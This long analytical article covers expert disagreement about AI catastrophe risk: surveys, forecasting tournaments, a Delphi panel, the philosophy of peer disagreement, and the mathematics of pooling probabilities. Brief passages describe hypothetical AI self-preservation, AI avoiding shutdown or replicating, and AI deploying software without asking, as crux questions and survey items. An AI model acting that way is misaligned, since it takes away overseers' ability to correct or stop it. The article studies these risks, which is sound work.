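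Part of the dispute is over whether existing methods can produce AGI, which is a separate question from alignment. Safety researchers were much more inclined than academics to believe they can. Someone who thinks those methods will never lead to anything dangerous can be unworried without having an opinion on whether alignment techniques will scale.

The survey provides little evidence that experts disagree simply because their interests differ. Respondents in industry disagreed more strongly than any other group that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time", averaging 1.86 compared with 2.14 for safety researchers, even though they might be expected to resent such work. But the industry group had fewer than twenty people, and people may not admit to such resentment in a survey.

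Field also tested how well respondents knew some basic AI safety concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give a system reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) The share who knew at most the name was 58% for scalable oversight and 33% for the alignment problem.

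A person can know an idea without knowing its name. In the survey, 51% of respondents expected advanced AIs to develop self-preservation drives, and at least 14% of respondents must have expected this while knowing little or nothing of the term "instrumental convergence". Respondents also had gaps in their own field, as 43% knew at most the name of empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in machine-learning theory.

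### Whether knowledge causes concern

People who knew less about AI safety concepts tended to worry less. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers.

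Field suggests that some researchers are sceptical because they don't know the research, not because they reject it. If so, teaching them about alignment should make them more concerned. But the concern may have come first, as it may have for people who choose to study alignment. Worried people have more reason to read about it, so knowledge and concern would be correlated even if the reading changed nobody's mind.

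Safety researchers alone could also produce much of the pattern, because they need these terms for their work and almost none of them can have agreed about the off switch. If they made up a third of the people familiar with scalable oversight, agreement among the rest of that group would be about 22%, compared with 15% for the whole group.

Field's survey included a small experiment on whether reading arguments changes respondents' views. Respondents read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field could not show that any text had a real effect. Only 87 people completed this part, about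 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also read for only five minutes, so the experiment did not test the effect of studying the subject in depth.

### Four months of persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to give participants a better chance of persuading one another through argument. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants went through four stages over four months. The organisers gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

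AI experts and superforecasters stayed far apart in their estimates of AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Experts also gave higher estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the difference was greatest for AI.

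Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, more so when no result was likely to embarrass them soon. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

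Forecasts that are extreme only about the long run could be reasonable, because someone who thinks the danger will come from systems that don't exist yet should give ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating what other people will say is harder to justify, and alignment researchers made a similar mistake when they overestimated their colleagues' pessimism.

Some readers blamed the tournament instead. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments for extinction risk, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant said engagement fell as the tournament went on.

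### Eight weeks of argument in pairs

The institute responded with a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023, which it reported in 2024. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The median time spent on the project was 80 hours for sceptics and 31 hours for concerned participants. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds.

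The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to politicians and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to a "takeover" that the definition didn't cover.

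Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the disagreement came from misunderstanding. When they asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the arguments people listed for their opponents closely matched those the opponents had listed themselves. The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the disagreement. The two sides' median estimates of the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 were 1% and 32%.

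### The cruxes, and how much of the gap they explain

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and their probability of catastrophe if it was. The researchers used these figures to calculate how much two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once both knew the answer. The figures below are medians over the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

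| Question to be settled by 2030 | Expected effect on the disagreement |
|---|---|
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown? | Narrows by 5.4% |
| Will an AI be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions? | Narrows by 2.8% |
| Will two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year? | Narrows by 2.1% |
| Will an AI write better AI-writing software and deploy it without asking? | Narrows by 1.6% |
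| Will US economic growth average at least 4% a year? | Narrows by 0.1% |
| Will most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution? | Widens by 2.0% |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved? | Widens by 10.3% |

Answering even the best question would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement. The shares for different questions can't be added together, because nobody gave forecasts that assumed several answers at once.

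The figures for one pair show how the calculation works. A sceptic with the alias Blake gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance, and a concerned participant, Yael, gave it 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Blake put the chance that METR would find the dangerous abilities at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. If METR finds them, Blake's forecast of catastrophe would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If METR doesn't, the gap would narrow to 19.2 points. The researchers combined the two forecasts into a 22% chance that METR would find the abilities, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before.

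That small reduction comes almost entirely from Yael becoming less worried if METR finds nothing, and it depends on the pair disagreeing about what METR will find. Each person's current estimate is already the average of the two they might hold later, weighted by probability, so if Blake and Yael had given a yes the same probability, the expected gap in percentage points would not have changed. A near-term question is therefore a poor crux for people who expect the same things to happen by 2030 but disagree about what comes afterwards.

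A yes answer would raise the sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave a yes answer only a 1% chance. Many of them distrusted theoretical arguments and said that real demonstrations of danger would persuade them more. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 came closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, so asking the same people again would be informative.

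A sceptic's low estimate of catastrophe doesn't necessarily mean they are confident in alignment techniques. Both the sceptics and the concerned group gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance of being found by 2030. If one were found, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%, but the sceptics' would not change. Many sceptics relied on other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone or the time AI would need to gain power in the physical world.

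Each group would learn most from hearing that people like themselves had changed their minds. For sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. For concerned participants, it was whether the alignment researchers' estimates would halve. The median sceptic would ignore the alignment researchers, and this is why that question was expected to widen the disagreement. (One of the five researchers, Paul Christiano, has since become more worried.)

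### Disagreements that no near-term question would settle

Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work (90% for sceptics, 88% for the concerned). But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The groups were closer about the distant future. Sceptics put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and concerned participants put it at 40%.

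The dispute is partly about timing. But two people can also reach similar totals by worrying about different outcomes, because the list of bad outcomes included a halving of the population and very low human well-being as well as extinction. The two groups' medians for the chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 were 0.02% and 12%.

The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants pointed out that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Sceptics argued that humanity would die out only if many things went wrong, while concerned participants thought its survival depended on many things going right.

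That last difference can produce a large gap by itself. If catastrophe requires ten independent steps, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 0.1%. If survival requires ten independent safeguards to hold, each with a 97% chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 26%. These figures are close to the two groups' initial medians.

The results suggest that the disagreement comes more from different starting assumptions and standards of proof than from missing information. But the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already taken part in the tournament and still put the chance of extinction below 1%. Argument may well work better on people who haven't made up their minds.

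Scientists in other fields also seldom convert each other. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had worked with an opponent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those researchers could at least run an experiment together, but nobody can run one that would settle AI researchers' disagreements about what happens by 2100.

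### Three anonymous rounds

People who argue under their own names may stick to a position to avoid losing face. The Delphi method is meant to reduce that pressure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), led by the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, used it with 272 experts. According to IDM, an Australian technology news site, panellists from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk anonymously over three rounds in late 2025, and could revise their answers after seeing how others had reasoned.

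The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Even if people took cost-effective precautions, it put five above 10% and all 24 above 5%. These numbers are similar to ESPAI's median for extinction or disempowerment, but they describe a far less severe event. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

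The experts didn't agree on what to worry about most. When they chose their top three concerns from 24 risks, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power, and 22.1% disinformation. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the leading concern was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

Agreement in a Delphi study would also be hard to interpret. Panellists might move closer because they had learned from each other's reasons, or because they had seen the middle of the group's estimates and didn't want to be far from it. Anonymity makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Organisers could compare the two effects by showing some panellists only the others' reasons and some only the others' estimates.

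### What to do when an equally informed person disagrees

Philosophers call someone your epistemic peer if they have the same evidence as you and are as good at judging it. In 2007 David Christensen described two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been right equally often before, but this time one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that each should treat the disagreement as evidence that they made a mistake, and should move towards the other's answer. Neither can dismiss the other's answer just by repeating the disputed calculation, because that calculation may be wrong.

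Adam Elga, writing in the same year, argued that you should think yourself no more likely to be right than a peer, unless you have some independent reason to. On this view the sceptics and the concerned group should have moved much further, if they regarded each other as peers. (How far depends on how one pools the numbers, since halfway between 0.12% and 20% is about 10% in percentage points but under 2% in odds.)

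Elga saw why people who disagree often don't regard each other as peers. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too, so each has reason to think the other judges such matters badly. Similarly, a concerned participant may think a sceptic is wrong about how fast AI will improve, whether it will seek power and how much theory is worth, and conclude that the sceptic isn't a peer on the risk of catastrophe. But anyone can use this reasoning to dismiss everyone who disagrees with them. Checking each group's past forecasts against what happened would be a more independent test, but the available records are too short to show which group is more accurate.

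Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of catastrophe. Sonja weighs it correctly and says 5%, while Timo makes a mistake and says 45%. If both move to 25%, Sonja gives up the right answer because of Timo's mistake. Kelly argued in 2005 that someone in Sonja's position could keep her view. He later gave the disagreement some weight, but still held that what each person should believe depends partly on the original evidence, so Timo should move further than Sonja.

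Kelly's view may describe what each friend ought to think, but they can't follow it without first knowing who made the mistake, and Timo also believes he weighed the evidence correctly. This matters less for a bill, which they can add up again on paper, than for a forecast of catastrophe that nobody can check. Still, Kelly's view gives people a reason to keep examining the arguments after they have compared numbers.

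A 1976 theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to go further than either view. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, rational Bayesians with identical priors (the same probabilities before seeing any evidence) can't disagree once their estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. They must also have common knowledge that both are rational.

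The tournament participants could see each other's forecasts and still disagreed, so at least one of these assumptions must have failed. The assumption of identical priors is the most doubtful. Someone who starts from the slow pace of most historical change has a different prior from someone who starts from the fate of less intelligent species, and the theorem doesn't determine which they should adopt. People may also doubt that others' stated probabilities are sincere, or that everyone has reasoned well. Karger and colleagues similarly say that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been ideal Bayesians.

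Even when the assumptions hold, two people can come to agree on a probability higher or lower than either of their estimates. Suppose Ursula and Viktor both think there is a 10% chance that a monitoring technique will fail on the next generation of models. Each then runs a separate test and gets a result that is three times as likely if the technique will fail as if it won't, so each now says 25%. If they know how the other reasons, each can infer the other's result from that number. Combining both results raises the odds of failure from 1:9 to 9:9, so they agree on 50%, whereas averaging their two estimates would give 25%.

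## How to combine the answers, and what a wide spread means

Suppose five researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 90%. A journalist who wants a single number could use any of three common methods: the median (10%), the mean (25.2%) or the geometric mean of odds (7.4%). The choice of method, which few readers hear about, can more than triple the headline figure.

### The rules and what they assume

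Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. For *n* people, the mean is

*p* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*) / *n*

The geometric mean of odds works on odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen. A 10% chance is odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. The rule multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the *n*th root and turns the result back into a probability. In logarithms, this is

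ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = (1/*n*) × the sum of ln(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*))

The five researchers' odds are 0.001, 0.0101, 0.111, 0.333 and 9. Their product is about 0.0000034, its fifth root is 0.080, and odds of 0.080 are a probability of 7.4%.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) argues that the right rule for pooling numbers depends on how they were produced, so anyone who pools them needs some idea of why they differ.

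The mean is exactly right when one of several equally likely cases holds and nobody knows which. Tammet and colleagues give the example of an ambiguous question about "Cambridge". If the probability of yes is 30% for the English city and 80% for the one in Massachusetts, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 55%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* applies the same reasoning to experts when one of them has taken everything into account and you can't tell which. The researcher who said 90% then has a one-in-five chance of being the right one, which contributes 18 of the mean's 25.2 percentage points.

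The geometric mean of odds averages the experts' evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the result as the belief of a hypothetical expert who started from the same prior as the others and received evidence of average strength. Averaging can understate the evidence when experts have seen different data, as an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* shows. You see a coin land heads 70 times in 100 tosses, and a colleague sees 30 heads in a different 100. If you pool your opinions about the coin's bias geometrically, you end up believing what someone would believe after 50 heads in 100 tosses, although together you have seen 100 heads in 200. The pooled opinion is centered on the right value but is less confident than it should be.

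If experts have entirely separate evidence and the same prior, their evidence should add up:

pooled odds = prior odds × the product of (each expert's odds ÷ prior odds)

This is how Ursula and Viktor, who both began at 10% and rose to 25% after separate tests, could agree on 50%. The rule's result depends heavily on the prior. For the five researchers, it is 2.2% if they all started from 10%, and about 1 in 300,000 if they all started from 50%. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) notes that descriptions of the rule often leave out the correction for the prior.

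### When each rule misleads

Very low answers barely move the mean, as with ESPAI's extinction question, but they lower the geometric mean of odds much more. In an example from AI Impacts, one person says 10% and another changes their answer from 1% to 0.1%. The mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* described ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket look like a bargain. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million.

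But a single extreme answer can dominate the geometric mean. If the researcher who said 0.1% had said one in a billion, the geometric mean would fall from 7.4% to 0.5%, while the mean would stay at 25.2%. An answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, or undefined if somebody else had answered 100%.

The geometric mean can also give probabilities that don't add up to the total everyone agrees on. Suppose Wanda gives 1% to extinction and 9% to disempowerment, and Xavier gives 9% to extinction and 1% to disempowerment. The geometric mean of odds is 3.1% for each outcome, or 6.1% in all, although Wanda and Xavier both put the total at 10%. The arithmetic mean gives 5% for each and 10% in all.

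The mean has a different inconsistency, in that the result depends on whether researchers' estimates are averaged before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two researchers say 1% and 20%, and then learn something ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Updating each estimate and then averaging gives 40%, while averaging first and then updating gives 54%. The geometric mean of odds gives 33% in either order. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can avoid both kinds of inconsistency. It adds that some statisticians aren't troubled by this, because a pooled probability isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one.

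A few extreme answers barely change the median, so jokes and typing errors do little to distort it, but the median also doesn't show how worried the most worried respondents are.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites studies in which the geometric mean of odds did very well on real data. Tammet and colleagues cite others in which forecasters improved their scores by "extremizing", which means multiplying the pooled log-odds by a number above 1 to make up for the lost confidence. Extremizing pushes the result away from 50%, which can be the wrong direction for a rare event. The right answer for Ursula and Viktor is 50%, but extremizing their 25% by a factor of two gives 10%, the same as if their tests had found nothing.

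### Why a thousand experts may count as five

Experts who have read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, so each additional expert adds less than the one before. Kahn derives a formula for equally good experts whose forecasts have a correlation of *ρ* once the outcome is given. A group of *N* such experts is worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. The last column below uses the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question in the 2024 ESPAI.

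| Correlation | 10 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | 1,489 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,489 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

However large the group, it never provides more evidence than 1/*ρ* independent experts would, where *ρ* is the correlation between its members' errors. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI researchers' views on catastrophe, and nobody can until there are outcomes to compare those views with. It is unlikely to be close to zero, since the researchers follow the same news and use many of the same models. A large survey can therefore measure researchers' beliefs very precisely but provide only as much evidence about AI as a few independent experts would.

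The correlation also affects the best pooled answer. Kahn considers two slightly overconfident experts who forecast a 70% and an 80% chance of an event that had even odds beforehand. If their forecasts are almost perfectly correlated, the best combination is a compromise, 76%. If the forecasts are independent, they reinforce each other and the best combination is 88%.

The person pooling the answers usually can't tell which case applies. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) models forecasters as using different parts of the available information, and notes that the aggregator sees only their forecasts. In the model used by *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025), each piece of information may be known to one expert, several or all of them. Ideally, the aggregator would count each piece once. A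 survey could partly do this by asking respondents which evidence had influenced them most.

### How ESPAI turns dates into a curve

Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution curve to each respondent's three points. For every future year, they take the mean of the probabilities on all the curves. Their published date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

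Averaging the years themselves would not work. When respondents in 2023 said how long it would take for HLMI to become 90% likely, the median answer was 50 years but the mean was about 457,000, because a few people wrote enormous numbers.

Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to test how much these choices matter, and AI Impacts published the results in December 2024. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three of a person's points. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that matched every point exactly, the pooled result hardly changed.

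Using the median of the curves instead of their mean made much more difference. The median starts lower than the mean and later overtakes it, so it implies more confidence about when the change will come. The difference is greatest for the question about automating every occupation. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents' curves are near 0% and many others near 100%. The mean reaches 20% in 2051 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of the curves stay very low for centuries.

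A date taken from such a divided group can be fragile. Suppose 51 of 100 people are sure that something will happen in 2035, and 49 are sure it will happen in 2135. The mean and median of their probabilities both reach 50% in 2035. If two of the 51 switch to 2135, both reach 50% in 2135 instead.

Adamczewski chose the median, mainly because it gives the same result whether one pools years or probabilities, but he had very low confidence that it was an improvement. He couldn't use the geometric mean of odds, because for almost any year many of the curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. To see what it would look like, he tried replacing extreme values with milder ones. When he raised every probability below 10% to 10% and lowered every one above 90% to 90%, the geometric mean roughly matched the ordinary mean.

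The same thing happens with the five researchers. If the two lowest answers become 10%, the geometric mean of odds rises from 7.4% to 25%, almost exactly the ordinary mean. Someone who uses the mean is therefore treating a researcher who says 0.1% much like one who says 10%. That is reasonable if very low answers mostly reflect overconfidence, but it discards a lot of information if they reflect knowledge.

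### What a wide spread proves

Whatever the right answer *t* is, and if *m* is the mean of the group's answers,

average of (*pᵢ* − *t*)² = (*m* − *t*)² + average of (*pᵢ* − *m*)²

The average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of their mean answer plus the variance of their answers. The variance measures only how far apart the answers are, so you can calculate it without knowing *t*. For the five researchers, it is 0.113.

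If the evidence supports a 25% chance of catastrophe, the group's mean is almost exactly right, but the individual answers have an average squared error of 0.113, which corresponds to a typical miss of 34 percentage points. If the evidence supports 1%, the mean is 24 points too high and the individual answers' average squared error rises to 0.172. Wide disagreement guarantees that individuals are inaccurate on average, but it doesn't show whether the group's mean is accurate. Katja Grace makes the same point in the AI Impacts FAQ.

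In Adamczewski's combined estimate, based on the ESPAI dates, a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and a quarter gave it more than 60%. Even if everyone else was exactly halfway between those figures, the typical individual error must be at least about 21 points.

This assumes everyone was answering the same question. If two people understood "full automation" differently, their different answers could both be right. Adamczewski notes that the answers depend so much on wording that a purist might call expert opinion unstable or undefined, rather than divided.

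The formula also shows that agreement doesn't prove accuracy. If all five researchers had said 10%, the variance would be zero, but they could all be wrong by the same amount. Pooling their answers would not reduce that shared error, because pooling only reduces errors that differ between people.

### Whether policymakers should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. Past cases or a trusted model could justify a probability in this way. Astronomers use both to estimate the risk from large asteroids, combining records of thousands of small impacts with physics. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither for extinction from AI, so they regard the estimates as guesses.

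They add that a forecaster's record can't make up for this, and give the example of two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second never reports less than 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

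That argument is strong for very small probabilities, but most ESPAI answers aren't that small. If a forecaster correctly gave a 10% chance to each of fifty unrelated events, there would be only a 0.5% chance that none of them happened. A habit of saying 10% about things that almost never happen would soon show up. The more serious objection to ESPAI's median is that people who forecast well on questions that can be checked may not forecast well on extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that pooling helps, since most forecasters may share the same biases. The formula for squared error supports this doubt, because averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the forecasters share.

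Narayanan and Kapoor's advice goes further than their scepticism about risk estimates supports. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in those claims either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the asymmetry by arguing that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a political principle, and people who care more about avoiding an irreversible disaster may put the burden on developers instead.

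Grace replies to such critics that guessing is unavoidable. Whether a government rushes a technology or regulates it, it is guessing how large the harms and benefits will be. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that where no good model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unacknowledged guesses.

The mathematics partly supports Grace. Since the variance can't be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts. A minister who would otherwise rely on one expert chosen at random should expect to do better with the mean. The mean isn't guaranteed to beat an expert chosen for good reasons, or a careful analysis, and Grace doesn't claim that it is. She calls the forecasts rough estimates, and thinks more dedicated analysis is often a better response to them than acting on the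 exact numbers.

She also says that the answers refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. This is her strongest point, because it doesn't depend on how accurate the answers are or how they are pooled. In 2024 about 760 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, and that number would be the same even if every researcher who didn't reply was unconcerned. Their answers don't show that the worry is justified.

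Hanania draws the opposite lesson from the same survey. Outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, he writes, but here "the field can't agree on anything". The quartiles he cites, 1%, 10% and 25%, are very far apart, but they also show that at least three-quarters of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 25% or less, so most expect humanity to avoid it. Despite the 25-fold gap between the lower and upper quartiles, 72% of respondents agreed that safety research should get more priority.

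One of Hanania's readers argued that policy should be very similar whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, because in either case the aim should be to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. This is true of some policies but not others, depending on what we would give up to adopt them.

### Reporting the spread

Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the pooled curve and the range of individual answers, and never only the year with a 50% chance. He suggests writing that the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, and that the middle half of experts ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048. This shows readers both how uncertain the median expert is and how much experts differ. Earlier ESPAI charts had a shaded band for the uncertainty in the average, which a casual reader could mistake for the range of opinion. A band containing 95% of the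 individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

A range still doesn't show how good the evidence is. The chance that a fair ten-sided die shows a seven is 10%, and so is the median answer on extinction or disempowerment, but readers should have more confidence in the first figure. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates likelihood and confidence separately. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, while "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

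Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, separate three parts of confidence: how sound the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions range, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI risk forecasts rest on weak evidence and that reasonable opinions about the risk range widely. The third part matters for deciding when to act. If a test due in six months could move a 10% estimate to 1% or 40%, it may be worth delaying an irreversible decision until the result is known.

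An honest summary of ESPAI might read: "The middle researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI. A quarter gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. These are personal judgements, and confidence in them is low." In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) similarly asks editors to explain whether a probability is someone's judgement or the output of a specified model, and to disclose relevant interests without treating them as proof of insincerity.

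According to AI Impacts' summary of a study on numerical uncertainty, stating the uncertainty makes people less confident in the number, "as it should", but is otherwise fine. This may reassure writers who fear that so many qualifications will make the public stop listening.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the range of opinion in words. According to Davila Montenegro, it reports wide disagreement about how likely a loss of control is, and finds that important evidence is missing. On its account, it is unclear when the danger might arise or what form it would take, but people may need to start preparing early. This separates the question of what to do from what will happen, and avoids presenting a guess as a measurement. But "wide disagreement" alone could describe experts whose estimates range from 1% to 5% or from 1% to 90%, and the difference can matter to a government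 deciding how much to spend.

### Choices that hold up across the spread

A government can sometimes decide whether to adopt a safety measure without knowing which expert is right. Suppose the measure would cut the probability of catastrophe by a tenth, for example from 10% to 9%. It is worth adopting if a tenth of the original probability, multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe, is more than the measure's cost. The table applies this test to the five researchers' answers for two possible measures.

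| | Cheap measure | Expensive measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, as a share of the loss from catastrophe | 1/20,000 | 1/50 |
| Worthwhile if the probability is above | 0.05% | 20% |
| Researchers whose answers support it | All five | Two (25% and 90%) |
| Supported by the median (10%)? | Yes | No |
| Supported by the mean (25.2%)? | Yes | Yes |
| Supported by the geometric mean of odds (7.4%)? | Yes | No |

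Neither the disagreement nor the pooling rule changes the decision on the cheap measure. The decision on the expensive one depends on the pooling rule, so a government should be very reluctant to act on the pooled number alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor set a stricter standard. They want policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Better security at AI companies might qualify, since it also protects them from ordinary thieves. All five researchers' answers support the cheap measure in the table, but it would fail this test if it had no other benefits. The reader who objected to their confidence also asked whether policies shouldn't be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

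Forecasts can also mislead a government because they already include what the forecaster expects it to do. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists may assume governments will restrict or ban dangerous AI. Suppose Zoe says 2% because she expects strict regulation, and would say 20% without it. Anyone who cites her 2% as a reason not to regulate has misunderstood her. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared this to an asteroid on course for Earth. The chance of an impact might be low because people would probably deflect it, but that would be no reason not to deflect it.

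A survey could ask for two probabilities of catastrophe, one with a particular policy and one without it. A government needs to know the difference between them, and researchers may disagree about that difference even when they agree on the overall risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would increase the danger, a higher probability of catastrophe would not be a reason to restrict it.
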